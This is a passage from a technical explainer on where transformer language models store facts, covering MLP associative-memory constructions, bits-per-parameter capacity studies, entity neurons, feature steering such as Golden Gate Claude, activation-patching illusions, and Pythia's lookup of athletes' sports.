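*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proved that such a matrix, with *d* rows and *d* columns, can store nearly *d*² associations if the vectors are randomly oriented and no two keys share a value. If all the keys are perpendicular to one another and all the values are too, it can store only *d*. The paper also proved that the capacity of MLP layers grows almost in proportion to the number of weights, though the capacity it could guarantee was well short of the theoretical limit.

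Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, closed this gap with a layer of gated neurons, a kind that is common in current models. A gated neuron has two sets of reading weights and multiplies the two results. The construction has three steps:

1. Fill both sets of reading weights with random numbers.
2. Run every key through the neurons and record the activations that it produces.
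3. For each fact, multiply the value vector by the activations that its key produced. Add up the results to get the writing weights.

The output for a key is again a sum of all the values, but each value is multiplied by roughly the *square* of the dot product between that key and the value's own key. Squaring makes small overlaps much smaller. In the example with Jordan and Ruth, the cross-talk would drop from 0.6 to 0.36, and the margin would rise from 0.4 to 0.64.

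For a layer with *m* neurons in a stream of *d* dimensions, they proved that the smallest margin over all *F* facts is at least

1 − C √(*F* log *F* / (*m d*))

where C is a constant. The margin stays positive if *m* × *d* grows in proportion to *F* log *F*. Since the number of weights is proportional to *m* × *d*, it grows at the slowest rate that the lower limit allows. The theorem assumes that keys and values point evenly in all directions. When they cluster, as they do in real models, the layer needs more weights. It also treats weights as exact real numbers, and limiting their precision raises the total number of bits by a further logarithmic factor.

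They also prove that, under mild conditions, *any* MLP layer is mathematically equivalent to a Hebbian memory of its own inputs and outputs. This includes layers with random weights, so the equivalence is not evidence that a layer has stored facts about the world.

In this construction, nothing about the facts goes into the reading weights, which are random. The facts are all in the writing weights, just as in the six-dimensional network. But this isn't true of every layer that stores facts. An earlier construction, by Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, puts the facts in the reading weights instead:

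1. Use a random matrix to compress each value vector into a short code. The length of the code only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of values.
2. Use the same matrix in the other direction to expand codes into vectors. This gives the writing weights.
3. Choose one set of reading weights at random, and solve a system of linear equations for the other set, so that every key produces the code of the right value.

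They illustrate the third step with especially simple keys, which are +1 on one axis, −1 on another and 0 everywhere else. A stream of 1,000 dimensions has room for 999,000 of these. The +1 activates one neuron, and the −1 selects one of that neuron's reading weights. Setting that weight to minus a given number makes the layer output that number for the key. The reading weights are then a table of answers, with a row for each position of the +1 and a column for each position of the −1. The writing weights depend on the list of possible values but not on which key goes with which value.

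### How trained layers compare

Both teams also trained layers of the same kind by gradient descent, the usual method, to store the same facts. In the 2025 experiments, the constructed layers needed about 20 times as many weights as the trained ones. By 2026, Garcia and colleagues had a version of their construction, with weights fitted to the particular keys and values, that needed only 6 to 10 times as many. In both cases, the number of weights grew with the number of facts at about the same rate in constructed and trained layers.

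The constructions therefore show that MLP layers can store facts at the best possible rate, and that a simple mechanism is enough. They don't show that trained layers use the same mechanism. Dugan and colleagues found one sign that constructed and trained layers have something in common. A measure of how easy the value vectors are to tell apart predicted how large a layer had to be about equally well for both.

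A layer also has to work inside a transformer. Attention brings information from other positions along with the key, so the MLP layer receives a somewhat distorted key, and small margins aren't enough. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, also had to make sure the transformer got its facts from the MLP layer, so they removed the connections that bypass the layer and froze some of the attention matrices. Otherwise the transformer could have learned the facts in its attention weights.

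One can repeat the exchange of writing weights from the beginning of this section on a larger scale, using a fact-storing layer inside a transformer. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on text about books and their authors, with the facts in a separately trained MLP layer. They then replaced that layer with one in which up to 10 percent of the books had different authors. They changed nothing else, so every book title still produced the same vector. The transformer gave the new authors for the changed books and the old authors for the rest, with a score of 0.999 out of 1, and its predictions of other text barely got worse. This is strong evidence that the facts were in the MLP layer, but the researchers had designed this transformer to keep them there. Changing single facts in ordinary trained models is harder.

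### How many bits a weight holds

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured the capacity of whole language models in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented up to 20 million people, chose a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer for each at random, and trained models on short biographies of them. Because the facts were random, the researchers could calculate exactly how much information there was to learn, which was 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. They then used the probabilities that a model gave to the right answers to work out how many of these bits it must have stored.

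Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter. This held for models with between one million and 500 million parameters, and depth and width made little difference. Models trained on each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter. With a little extra training, the models could answer questions such as when someone was born, so they had not just memorized sentences.

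At 2 bits per parameter, the facts about a million of these people, including their names, fit into about 27 million parameters, or about 27 per person. In a small model with a 768-dimensional stream, a single neuron has 1,536 weights, enough for more than 50 people. A model this full can't give each person a neuron, so the facts have to share weights, as they do in the constructed layers.

The higher estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter by Morris and colleagues is for random strings. Their models only had to reproduce the strings, without having to find a fact when asked about it in different words. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) takes a similar approach with random labels and finds only 0.78 bits per parameter. The number clearly depends on the material and the training, but in all three studies the amount stored grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

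This growth is evidence that the facts are in the weights. Morris and colleagues report figures for two models with a stream of 64 dimensions. The one-layer model had 185,000 parameters and stored 0.73 million bits, and the eight-layer model had 535,000 parameters and stored 2.05 million bits. Both had the same vocabulary size and a vector of 64 numbers for each token. All the additional parameters were in the additional layers, and each stored about 3.8 bits. If the models had stored what they memorized in the token vectors, adding layers would not have increased how much they could store.

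Mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative MLP layers, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li trained such models with 32 experts, which used 8.8 percent of their parameters at a time. Ordinary models with the same total number of parameters had only 1.3 times the capacity. A model's capacity therefore depends much more on how many weights it has than on how many it uses at once.

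Models trained on real text show the same pattern. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions about facts of varying obscurity. The logarithm of the parameter count accounted for 91 percent of the variation in scores. In mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted scores better than the number of parameters used for each token. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments, because larger models usually also train on more text.

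Capacity measurements can show that a fact is stored in the weights, but not in which ones. They don't give a reason to place facts in MLP layers rather than attention. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed all MLP layers from their models, the remaining weights still stored about 2 bits each after 1,000 exposures, and Nichani and colleagues proved that attention weights can replace an MLP layer in a simple recall task. Capacity measurements also can't show whether the fact that Jordan plays basketball is in the weights that write his direction or in those that read it, since both count as parameters.

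## Turning up one number: the Obama neuron and the Golden Gate Bridge feature

Researchers don't choose which weights of an ordinary language model will hold a fact, but they can change a single number inside the model while it runs and see which facts it still recalls. Neuroscientists have long debated whether brains contain "grandmother cells", neurons that each respond to one particular person or thing. Yona and colleagues looked for similar neurons in seven open language models and called the ones they found entity cells. An entity is anything with a name, such as a person, a city or a film. Their clearest results come from Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers.

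### Finding a neuron for each name

They listed 200 popular entities. For each one, they ran the model on short prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. Only the attribute differs between these prompts, so a neuron with the same high activation on all of them is probably responding to the name.

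Some neurons have much larger activations than others on any text. To make them comparable, Yona and colleagues subtracted each neuron's average over 399 general prompts and divided by its standard deviation on those prompts. They then scored each neuron on the resulting values, *z*:

stability = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z*)

Suppose three prompts about Trump give a neuron *z* values of 9, 10 and 11. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 0.8, so the neuron scores about 122. A neuron with values of 0, 10 and 20 has the same mean but scores only 12, because its values vary more. A neuron with values of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 is consistent but also scores 12, because it responds weakly. The neuron with the highest score became the candidate for that entity.

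For 99 percent of the entities in Qwen2.5-7B, the candidate was in one of the first six layers, although the ranking covered all 28. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", which are also ordinary words. The candidate for Barack Obama was neuron 10,941 in layer 2, and most misspellings and rephrasings of his name produced the same candidate. "FBI" and the agency's full name shared a candidate, and so did "Paris" in several scripts. These neurons therefore respond to more than one sequence of tokens, which suggests they detect whom or what the text is about.

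Some candidates are less specific than that. The score compares prompts about one entity with general prompts, not with prompts about other entities, so the same neuron can rank first for two entities. This happened with Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, with Japan and the Empire of Japan, and with Troy and Helen of Troy. A shared neuron's activation can't determine whether the model recalls facts about Madrid or the football club, so something else in the activation vector must distinguish them.

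### Suppressing the neuron

A neuron that is active whenever the text mentions Obama might have no role in recalling facts about him. To test this, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by smaller and smaller numbers, down to −3, and measured how likely the model found the right answers about him. On their scale, 1 is normal recall, and the low end depends on how likely the model finds the same answers for unfamiliar names.

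At −3, recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump under the same suppression of the Obama neuron fell only to 0.996. The model could still write fluently but had lost much of its access to facts about Obama. The same test succeeded for 131 of the 200 entities, including 56 of 82 places and 26 of 48 people. It failed for George Washington and Mark Twain. The neuron that Troy shares with Helen of Troy passed for the city but not for Helen, so it may respond mostly to the word "Troy".

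Multiplying a neuron's output by −3 makes it write the opposite of its usual vector at three times the usual strength. Suppose four neurons each add one unit of an "Obama" direction to the stream. Switching one off would leave three units, and the model might recall everything as before. Multiplying its output by −3 would cancel the three units from the others and leave zero. The experiment therefore shows that recall depends on the direction the Obama neuron writes, but other neurons may write it too.

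### Activating the neuron without the name

For the opposite experiment, Yona and colleagues took the name out of the question and put an X in its place, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They set the hidden vector at the X, in the neuron's layer, to an average over entities, which indicates that X is some entity without indicating which. Then they changed the activation of a single neuron to

*m* + α (*v* − *m*)

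where *m* is the neuron's value in the average vector and *v* is its value when the real name is present. With α = 1, the neuron has the activation that Obama's name would normally give it. They tried nine values of α, from 1 to 200, and kept the one that worked best for each entity.

They asked two questions about each of the 131 entities that had passed the suppression test, and counted the model as correct if the answer's first token was among its five most likely next tokens. Qwen2.5-7B answered 109 of the 262 questions correctly when given the real name, so they used those 109. With X in place of the name and the right neuron turned up, the model answered 63.3 percent of them correctly. With the average vector alone, or with a neuron that belonged to a different entity, it answered 1.8 percent correctly in each case.

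One neuron was nearly always as good as several. Of the 79 entities in this comparison, 41 passed with only the top-ranked neuron, and 42 passed with the top five.

In these experiments, the researchers changed only which neuron they turned up, and how far, for each entity. Picking one of the model's roughly 530,000 neurons takes about 19 bits, and specifying its activation takes a few more. The question contained no names, so the model must have got the name of Obama's wife from its weights. Turning up one number was enough to select it.

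### Which weights supplied the answer

The writing weights of the Obama neuron are among the weights that could have supplied it. Two explanations fit the results.

In one explanation, the neuron's output means something like "this is Barack Obama", and later layers then add facts about him. Yona and colleagues favour this explanation. They compare entity cells to a vocabulary, in which each neuron moves the model towards a state for one entity, and this state gives access to facts held elsewhere. The neurons' position fits this explanation, since most of them have more than 20 layers after them. The neuron that Madrid shares with Atlético de Madrid also fits, because if it added the facts itself, it would add facts about the city whenever the text was about the club.

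On the other explanation, the neuron's writing weights already have components for "Michelle", "Hawaii" and "Democratic". Turning it up would then make all these words more likely, and the question would only have to make a name more likely than a place. The scoring can't rule this out, because it counts an answer as correct if its first token is among the model's top five. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that scores of this kind can reflect "lexical priming", in which a word becomes more likely only because it is associated with the entity. Turning up the wrong neuron doesn't control for this, since that would prime the wrong words. Two questions per entity are also too few to show that the neuron gives access to everything the model knows about the entity.

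The test would be the same as for the "chemist" component of the Franklin direction, namely whether a simple reader can extract "Michelle" from the vector at the X right after the neuron writes to it, or only some layers later. The answer could well differ between facts.

### Other models

The results for Qwen2.5-7B also hold in the version trained further to follow instructions, where 190 of the 200 entities each kept the same candidate neuron and 123 passed the suppression test. The results are much weaker in models from other developers. The table shows how many entities passed each test, with the top five neurons turned up in the injection test. An entity passed the injection test if the right answer's probability was at least 30 percent of what it is when the real name is present, and clearly higher than in both controls.

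| Model | Passed suppression (of 200) | Of those, passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo, suppressing an entity's neuron also reduced recall about the control entity. Even Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B, gave noisier results.

The method ranks single neurons, so it misses any entity that a model represents with a combination of twenty. Such combinations are likely, since a model doesn't have enough neurons to give every entity its own. The table therefore doesn't justify concluding that Llama and Mistral keep their facts somewhere other than their weights. It does show that a neuron per famous person is one possible arrangement, and that most of the models in it rely on this arrangement much less than Qwen2.5-7B does.

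### Getting a name back from one vector

If the early layers turn a name into a representation of the entity it names, the activation vector at the end of the name should be enough to identify that entity. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested this by trying to recover the name from the vector. They ran a model on a sentence, saved the activation vector at the last token of a name, and fed it into the same model in place of an ordinary token. They also gave the model a second vector, trained to prompt it to write out a name. This second vector was the same for every name, and the model received no other input.

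With vectors from the middle layers, the best models reproduced up to 65 percent of names exactly. Most of the names had several tokens. For example, the vector for "Eiffel tower" was saved at the position of "tower", and the model had to produce "Eiffel" too. When Morand and colleagues repeated the experiment with random three-token sequences, the success rate was 9 percent. Models evidently treat names differently from arbitrary strings.

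Success depended mainly on how often a name occurs in training text, and less on its length. The model could usually recover a common name from the one vector, but typically couldn't recover the whole of a rare one. A single vector has room for rare names, since Morand and colleagues could train one from scratch to make the model write almost any name. Models can retrieve a name's earlier tokens through attention, which is probably why they don't pack rare names into one vector. When the original sentence was available, exact matches rose to 93 percent.

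The model mistakenly wrote "Yangon", the current name of the same city, from the vector for "Rangoon", and "John Major" from the vector for "Major". "Wenchang" became "Changsha", another Chinese city, and several footballers became different footballers. If the model had only been unpacking the original tokens from the vector, it would not have added a first name or updated the name of a city. In these cases the vector identified the entity, or something close to it, and the weights supplied a name. They may have done so while the model was writing, or already in the layers below the one the vector came from.

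An unlimited reader could recover even the rare names, since different prompts almost surely produce different vectors. But the model, when prompted with one trained vector, can mostly use only the names already stored in its weights.

### Turning up a direction in Claude

A concept direction usually involves many neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of directions from their smallest autoencoder with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 percent of the directions, they found no neuron with a correlation above 0.3. But a researcher can turn up the coefficient of a direction in much the same way as the activation of a neuron.

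Their best-known example, from May 2024, is the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet. Its strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, in many languages and in pictures. When they fixed its coefficient at ten times its maximum, the model identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The public could try such a model for 24 hours in a demonstration called *Golden Gate Claude*.

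The experiment shows that the direction strongly influences what the model writes about. It is less informative than the Obama experiment about where the facts are, because Templeton and colleagues didn't score factual answers and set the direction's strength far outside its normal range. Suppose the bridge direction overlaps with a "San Francisco" direction by 0.1, and the two directions have similar maximums. At its normal maximum, the bridge direction contributes a tenth as much "San Francisco" as a strong mention of the city would. At ten times that maximum, it contributes as much as the mention would. If the model then mentions San Francisco, it may have retrieved the bridge's location, or it may just have read the overlap.

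The same researchers found a direction for addition that gives a cleaner result. It is active on the names of code functions that add numbers, including functions that do so only by calling another function. They showed the model a function that multiplies its two inputs and asked for the output when the inputs are 1 and 2. Normally the model answered 2. When they set the addition direction to five times its maximum, the model answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum of its inputs. No direction could contain the sum of every pair of numbers. The direction selected addition as the operation, and the rest of the model applied it to the 1 and the 2.

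Directions for errors in code behave similarly. Setting the coefficient of one such direction to three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made the model ignore a real bug and give the output the code would have produced without the bug. That output depends on the program, so the direction doesn't contain it.

### A signal that means "known name"

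Some directions affect whether a model recalls anything, without selecting any particular fact. Researchers at Anthropic studied this in a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by asking it which sport Michael Jordan plays and which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model declined to answer the question about Batkin, which is an invented name.

They found that the model declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user addresses the assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When Michael Jordan's name appears, features for Jordan activate "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow the model to answer "basketball".

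Next, they turned up the "known" features in the question about Batkin. Instead of declining, the model named a sport, apparently at random, and sometimes chose chess. Turning up the Obama neuron in a similar way produced right answers because the weights held facts for it to select. The "known" features aren't tied to any sport. Here they only suppress the model's default refusal, and they can do this only because later components have weights that respond to them in this way.

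This mechanism can also fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The "known" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognized his name, although it couldn't recall a paper. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The signal that a name is familiar is therefore separate from the facts about the person.

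This explanation is probably incomplete. The interventions needed activations far above those on the original prompts, and turning up the features for unfamiliar names didn't make the model decline to answer about Jordan. But independent evidence supports the main idea. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that detect whether a model recognizes an entity, such as an athlete. A workshop version of the paper reports that changing the coefficients of these directions can make a model refuse questions about entities it knows, or invent attributes for ones it doesn't.

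### Right answers by unusual routes

In all these experiments, researchers infer how a model normally works from an abnormal state. An intervention might produce the right answer by a route that the model doesn't otherwise use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed how this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* They studied activation patching, in which researchers run a model on one input but replace some of its activations with those from another input. The researchers can replace a whole vector or only its component along one direction.

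Suppose a component's output has two entries. The first is 1 for input A and −1 for input B, but no later weights read it. The second is 0 for both inputs, and later weights do read it. Replacing one output, (1, 0), with the other, (−1, 0), therefore has no effect on later computation. Now suppose a researcher patches only along the diagonal, the direction (0.71, 0.71), changing B's vector in that direction until its dot product with the diagonal matches A's. The result is (0, 1), so later weights read a 1 in the second entry, where both inputs produce 0.

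The diagonal combines two entries, one that varies without affecting the answer and another that affects the answer but stays constant. A researcher who patches along the diagonal could easily conclude that the model uses this direction to tell A from B. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They expect it to be common when researchers use an optimizer to find the direction that changes the answer most.

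They also found it in real models. In GPT-2 XL, they took 40 pairs of facts, such as which cities the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are in. For each pair, they optimized a direction in an MLP layer's hidden activations so that patching along it would change the model's answer for one landmark to its answer for the other. This often worked, but the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the layer's writing weights ignore. Replacing all of the layer's hidden activations also had almost no effect. A successful patch was therefore no evidence that the layer held the fact.

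Makelov and colleagues compared patching in an MLP layer and in the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model chooses between two names to complete a sentence. In the MLP layer, patching along the best direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47 percent. Without the part of the direction that later weights ignore, the reduction was 13.5 percent, and replacing the whole activation slightly increased the preference. In the residual stream, the three methods roughly agreed, with reductions of 141, 128 and 124 percent. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in places like the residual stream, which information can't bypass, and checking the result by other means.

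Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Atticus Geiger co-wrote both papers. They take a network from the original argument that copies its input *x* by computing three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputting their dot product with (0, 2, 1). The third value obviously carries the signal. When the input is 1, replacing the third value with 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. But if one first removes the part of the third axis that the output weights ignore, the output only reaches 1.8, so by this test even the right direction looks like an illusion.

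Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 Small weak, because patching in the MLP layer reversed the model's choice of name in at most 4.2 percent of cases. They would regard a well-supported example as a discovery about the network's hidden structure. Makelov and colleagues concede part of this in the longer version of their paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), where they write that it isn't clear that explanations in terms of whole components should take precedence over those in terms of directions.

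In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) make the dispute measurable by comparing the effect of patching a direction with the effect of replacing the whole vector at the same place. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the example with two entries, patching along the diagonal changes the second entry by +1, patching along the other diagonal changes it by −1, and replacing the whole vector changes it by 0.

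In a small Qwen model, an optimized direction moved the answer about a film review three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Such excess effects mostly disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz set the optimizer to match the normal effect instead of maximizing it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted pathways in language models and confirmed that the pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt. On a task about gender, when the pathways were of a kind that shows up in individual units, 81 to 100 percent of successful optimized interventions worked mainly through them.

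Some unnatural activations are harmless because later layers ignore them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes these from activations that trigger hidden pathways.

The objection is weaker against the Obama neuron than against an optimized direction. Yona and colleagues chose the neuron for its activation on prompts about Obama, and its writing weights are part of the original model, so no later optimization could have put the answer into them. The Golden Gate Bridge direction also comes from a method that doesn't optimize for the model's answers.

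The strength of the intervention is a bigger concern. Yona and colleagues picked it for each entity by how well it worked, and it could be up to 200 times the normal difference between the entity and the average. At that strength, the neuron might activate later components that Obama's name leaves inactive. The right answers would still have come from the weights, but the model might not normally retrieve them this way. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of strengths can make the results look too good and call a test with one fixed strength an important next step.

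## How Pythia looks up an athlete's sport

Turning up the Obama neuron gets facts out of a model in an abnormal state. In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how a model recalls facts when it simply completes a sentence. They used Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions, and traced how it recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

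Each prompt began with an example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by an unfinished line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 percent, so the full model's accuracy was 100 percent by construction. A few of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

### Why adding up the name isn't enough

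Pythia can't store Michael Jordan's sport with the token "Michael" or "Jordan", because many other people have those names. Attention can bring both tokens together at one position, but the Google DeepMind team points out that this doesn't solve the problem.

Suppose the vector at the end of a name is the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. A component that takes a dot product with this sum is then giving each part of the name a score and adding the two scores. Whatever its reading weights are,

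score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

because both sides add up the same four parts. Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball. If each of them scores 1, the other two names also score 2 in total, so at least one of them looks like a basketball player too. But nothing about Jordan and Tim Duncan suggests that somebody called Michael Duncan plays basketball. The invented athletes Anna Berg and Ivan Holt posed the same problem in an earlier section.

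As in that example, nonlinear neurons can solve this problem by activating only when both parts of a name are present. Somewhere between the name and the answer, Pythia has to do something like this for every athlete whose sport it can look up.

### Working back from the answer

The team started at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce "basketball". For each attention head and MLP layer, they replaced its direct contribution to the output scores with its contribution on a prompt about an athlete in another sport. Only a few components made much difference. The most important heads mostly drew on the last token of the athlete's name, which suggests that the sport was already represented there.

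The head with the largest effect was head 20 in layer 16 (L16H20). It also contributes indirectly, because the next five heads get a large part of their effect from what L16H20 writes at the name.

Once a head has determined which position to draw on, it multiplies the vector *x* at that position by a fixed matrix M and adds the result at the current position. To score a word, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with an output vector *u* for that word. Leaving out normalization, the head's contribution is

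score for "basketball" = *u* · (M*x*) = (Mᵀ*u*) · *x*

where Mᵀ is M with rows and columns swapped. Mᵀ*u* is a set of reading weights for "basketball", and anyone can compute it from the model's weights without running the model on any text. For example, suppose that M swaps the two entries of a vector and *u* is (0, 1). Then Mᵀ*u* is (1, 0). If *x* is (2, 1), M*x* is (1, 2), and both sides of the equation give 2.

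The team computed these reading weights for all three sports and used them as a probe on the vectors that enter layer 16 at the end of each name. The probe picked the right sport for 98 percent of the athletes. Some errors probably come from long names, where the model can recognize the athlete before the last token and L16H20 draws on an earlier token. The probe consists of weights that the model itself uses to produce the answer, rather than weights fitted to examples.

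### Five layers for the lookup

The same probe also works on vectors from much earlier layers. It is right for about 90 percent of athletes after layer 6 and improves little after layer 8. Several later MLP layers also affect the answer, but the team suspects that they strengthen the representation of a sport that earlier layers have already computed.

The team ran Pythia on bare names, preceded by just a start marker, to test whether it looks up the sport only because the prompt asks for it. The probe was only slightly less accurate, so the model retrieves Jordan's sport even when nothing in the text asks for it.

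Next, the team replaced the output of every attention head from layer 2 onward with its average, which also did little damage. Doing the same in layer 0 or layer 1 did severe damage. So the first two layers combine the parts of the name at its last token, and the MLP layers can then find the sport without more information from other positions. The table shows the probe's accuracy as the model is simplified.

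| Version of the model | After layer 6 | After layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged up to that layer | about 90% | 98% |
| Bare names, attention averaged from layer 2 on | 85% | 94% |
| The same, with MLP layer 1 also averaged | 81% | 90% |

For names with two tokens, the input to layer 2 is close to the sum of a vector for the first name, a vector for the surname and a constant. The two name vectors come from different tables, so "Duncan" has a different vector as a first name than as a surname. MLP layers 2 to 6 perform the lookup by turning this sum into a vector from which a dot product can extract the sport.

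### What the vector holds afterwards

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, uses the example of Jordan's sport to argue for something close to the key view. On this account, the "Michael Jordan" feature is only a trigger, and the content is in the weights that respond to it. But Beckmann also distinguishes facts stored in a model's weights from facts active in a particular run, much as philosophers distinguish standing beliefs from those a person is currently thinking about.

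Both kinds are visible in Pythia. A simple reader can recover little about Jordan's sport from the vector before layer 2 but much more after layer 6. The key view is therefore wrong if it is meant to cover the whole vector after layer 6.

A linear probe with 2,560 adjustable weights could memorize almost any assignment of sports to 1,500 athletes. To rule out memorization, the team also trained probes on some athletes and tested them on others, and these probes were also accurate by layer 6. They had no information about the test athletes, so those athletes' sports must come from the vectors.

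Pythia also knew at least eight other facts about Jordan, including the state where he went to college, the year of his NBA draft, his shirt number and the film *Space Jam*. If each has a direction of its own, his vector looks something like

*x* ≈ c₁ (plays basketball) + c₂ (Chicago) + c₃ (North Carolina) + …

Facts that don't fit into the coefficient of a "Michael Jordan" direction can therefore be in the coefficients of other directions. The team showed this only for an athlete's sport, so the case for other facts depends on broader studies.

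Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, looked for such facts in GPT-2 and GPT-J. They took the vector at the end of a name, used it to score every word as if it came from the model's last layer, and measured what share of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share was 4 percent in GPT-2 and 12 percent in GPT-J for the average of the name's token vectors before any layer had run, and it rose to close to 50 percent in the upper layers. The increase came mainly from the early MLP layers.

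The vector for the quarterback Joe Montana produced "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". The vector for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, produced "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The measure counts related words, whether or not they are true of the person.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested specific relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate one matrix W and one constant vector *b* for the formula

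answer vector ≈ W × subject vector + *b*

and applied it to new subjects. If the formula works, the vector for Miles Davis already contains "trumpet" in a form that the same W can extract for any musician. For 48 percent of 47 relations, the formula gave the model's own answer for most subjects. It worked much less well on token vectors from before the early layers had processed them, so the lookup matters here too.

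It failed for other relations, such as the name of a company's CEO, even though the model answered correctly. Those facts may be in the vector in a form that no single matrix can extract, or later layers may still have to look them up.

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each of these matrices to the subjects of other relations and found that many still worked. The matrix for the gender people associate with an occupation even did better on personality traits than the matrix for the gender people associate with those traits. Christ and colleagues conclude that the matrices extract broad properties, such as "country" or "gender", from many types of subject. This strengthens the case that the vectors have content in a shared format, but it makes that content coarser. For example, a matrix for "was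 born in" may only extract the country most strongly associated with a person.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on five language models, using facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, and tested the probes on new subjects. On a separate benchmark built from Wikipedia, limited to facts that the models knew, the probes' first choice among all possible tokens was right 53 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always giving the most common answer. Accuracy rose through the layers and peaked about three quarters of the way up. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) used a different kind of probe and also found that models encode relations largely linearly, especially grammatical tense.

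### What still depends on the reader

The reading weights for "basketball" depend on L16H20's matrix and the word's output vector. Swapping the output vectors for "basketball" and "baseball" would make Pythia output "baseball" as Jordan's sport from the same activation vector, as with the swapped writing weights in the hand-built network.

However, this dependence is much weaker than the one before the lookup. A reader needs information about Jordan to get his sport from his name, but after layer 6 it can get the sport from the vector using only three directions, which are the same for every athlete.

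Some readers are less generic. Geva and colleagues found that attention heads extracted the answer in about 70 percent of the cases they studied, and that the weights of these heads often encoded the link between a subject and its attribute. Such a head may supply part of the fact it appears to read from the vector.

The answer also depends on the rest of the prompt. When Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words, which specify the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, at earlier layers. The model seems to process the relation before it extracts the answer. In Pythia, MLP layer 1 appears to help with a related step by marking the name as an athlete's, which affects whether later heads look up a sport. The layer adds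 little information about which sport it is.

### Inside the lookup

The five MLP layers have about 50,000 neurons, and the Google DeepMind team wanted to know how they store the athletes. They started with the simplest explanation they could think of that didn't need one neuron per athlete. In this explanation, many neurons each respond to the full names of a few athletes and directly write every fact that the model knows about them. It makes three predictions, which all failed:

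- The layers should work in parallel, without needing each other's results. But cutting the connections between them made the model worse, especially the connections from layer 2.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about Jordan. The team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about him. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for the years of his NBA draft and of an Olympic Games, which had a moderate correlation.
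- The neurons that feed L16H20 should combine the first name and surname themselves.

To test the last prediction, the team measured how much more a neuron responds to a full name than its parts can explain:

activation(Michael Jordan) − activation(other Jordans) − activation(other Michaels) + activation(neither)

A neuron that responds only to the full name scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while one that just adds up the parts scores 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Typically, only about 23 percent of a neuron's score came from its own nonlinearity. The rest was already in its input, so earlier layers had done most of the combining.

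Beckmann illustrates recall with a single "Michael Jordan" neuron that retrieves a whole row of facts in one step, and calls this example idealized. In Pythia, different facts about one person involve different neurons, and recall takes several layers.

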